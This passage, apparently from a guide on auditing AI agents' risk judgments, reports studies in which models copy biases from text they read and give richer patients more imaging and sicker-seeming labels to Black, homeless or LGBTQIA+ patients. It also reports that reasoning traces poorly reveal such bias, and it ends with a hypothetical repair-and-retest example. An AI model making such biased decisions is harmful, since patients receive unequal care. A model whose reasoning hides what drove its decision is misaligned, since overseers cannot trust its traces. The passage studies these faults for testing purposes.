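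This fits prospect theory, but GPT-5 was partly following instructions. The prompts gave the travellers ten personalities, from a cautious retired worker to a video blogger who "actively embraces uncertainty". Travellers described as risk-averse took the steady route 73% of the time, and those described as risk-seeking took it 7% of the time. The overall share taking the steady route therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind the researchers created.

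The shift towards the variable route can also be a reasonable response to the stakes. Where the shift was strongest, the steady route was never on time and the variable route was on time for 30% of trips, so a traveller who cares mainly about punctuality should take the variable route. Even among the retired workers, who were travelling to hospital, only 17% chose the steady route.

The study also reports a loss-aversion figure of 1.43, meaning that a minute of lateness counts 1.43 times as much as a minute saved. None of the cases behind this figure compared a gain with a loss. The figure could therefore arise because travellers distinguished more sharply between two bad routes than between two good ones, even if they had no special dislike of losses.

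### Biases copied from descriptions of people

An agent can acquire a bias without anyone giving it a personality. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of either currency and a sure payment in one of them. When the sure payment was also 10, so that a preference cost nothing, in 37.5% of runs the models took it only if it was in the popular currency. When it was 5, half the value of the lottery, they still did so in 17% of runs.

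In a second experiment, the prompt said that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this choice isn't evidence that people like Tenits better. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In all its written answers, GPT-4o interpreted the choices as a preference for Tenits.

The researchers then tested loss aversion with coin flips that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Before choosing, the models read about a fictitious experiment in which people had avoided losses or sought gains. The models' choices shifted in the same direction as the behavior they had read about, by nearly the same amount whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43.

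Scientific papers had a similar effect, even though they describe loss aversion as a bias. Without a paper, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After reading the abstract of a review that put the human figure at 1.96, it weighted them 1.79 times as heavily. At that weighting, it would refuse a coin flip to win $6 if it could lose more than about $3.35. After reading an abstract that put the human figure at 1.07, it weighted losses 1.04 times as heavily as gains. Qwen's figures changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05.

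The prompt told the models to answer using only the paper, so some of this effect comes from them following instructions. The experiments also changed what the models read just before deciding, so they are only indirect evidence that models acquire biases in this way during training. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested only these two models, both now old.

The text an agent reads at work before deciding is a more immediate concern. Suppose the warehouse agent's files include an audit that criticises staff for running faulty lifts to meet delivery times. The audit is a warning, but the agent might read it as a description of what people do and copy them. The tester can delete the audit, or replace it with one that describes careful staff, and see whether the $1 million rate rises.

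### Patient details in clinical decisions

In a clinic, an agent may also weigh risk and cost differently depending on the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social details about the patient. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income ones.

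Imaging costs money but lowers the risk of missing a serious condition. If the models order it more readily for richer patients with the same symptoms, they are in effect accepting a higher cost to protect those patients. The models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They sent some LGBTQIA+ groups for mental health assessment six to seven times as often as other patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

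A single result for "the clinic" can hide differences between tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that the biases changed with the clinical task and the patient characteristic. Qwen, for example, recommended more transfers for uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication. Averages can also hide biases that depend on a combination of characteristics. If an agent rated Black women as less urgent and Black men as more urgent than other patients, its average for Black patients might look normal. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined sex and race together in emergency triage.

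How the agent learns a patient's identity may matter too. The pain-management audit predicted that models would treat patients equally when the prompt stated their race but rate pain lower when only a name suggested that the patient wasn't white. The audit changes nothing else in the prompt. A tester who used only explicit labels would miss such a bias.

Reasoning traces don't reliably reveal such biases. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models, using non-clinical tests. In most cases the correlation between the two was below 0.6, so bias in the reasoning accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers.

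The model's internal states may show more. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in a small part of OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, while information about race was more spread out. Changing this information inside the model let the researchers study implicit biases in clinical tasks.

Neither study shows a clinical bias in a model's activations that was missing from its reasoning. To look for one, a tester could pick cases where the reasoning trace never mentions gender, then replace the internal signal for a female patient with the one for a male patient. If the agent now orders the scan, gender affected the decision even though it doesn't appear in the trace. The tester should also try random signals of equal size as replacements, in case any disturbance of the model leads to more scans.

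### Fixing the fault and testing again

The two faults in the worked example need different repairs. In the clinic, the agent overestimates the risk, so the tester could have a separate program calculate the expected number of injuries and give it to the agent. If the overestimate was the main problem, the clinic rate should fall from $9 million to about $4.5 million. Telling the agent to value injuries less would produce a similar figure, but the agent would still believe the steriliser was twice as dangerous as it is, and might tell the staff so.

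In logistics, the agent assesses the risk correctly, so better risk figures won't help. The owner could state in the instructions that the company will spend up to $4 million to prevent one expected injury, or the developer could train the model on decisions that follow this rule.

Showing the agent several cases at once is an easier option. When GPT-4o judged all the coin flips together, Yechiam and Tarabeih found that the copied bias appeared only where gains and losses were equal, so following it cost nothing. A warehouse agent might likewise value injuries more consistently if it saw the pump case next to the lift case. But it would need to see such a comparison before every real decision, because there is no evidence that the effect lasts.

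The retest should use new scenarios, since the agent may otherwise do well only on the cases that guided the repair. It should also cover all three fields. Suppose it gives these rates:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | $4 million | $6 million |
| Clinic | $9 million | $4.6 million |
| Logistics | $1 million | $3.9 million |

Both repairs worked in the domains the tester targeted, but the agent now spends more than intended at the plant. Perhaps the plant agent also received the new instruction about injuries, which it didn't need. A sensible next step would be to give that instruction only to the warehouse agent and test again.

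The tester should also run the unrepaired agent on the new scenarios. If she had screened eleven fields and picked logistics because it had the lowest rate, that rate would probably have been low partly because of bad luck in the choice of scenarios. A second set would then give a higher rate even if the repair had done nothing. If the old agent's rate on the new scenarios is $1.8 million and the repaired agent's is $3.9 million, only the $2.1 million difference is evidence that the repair worked.
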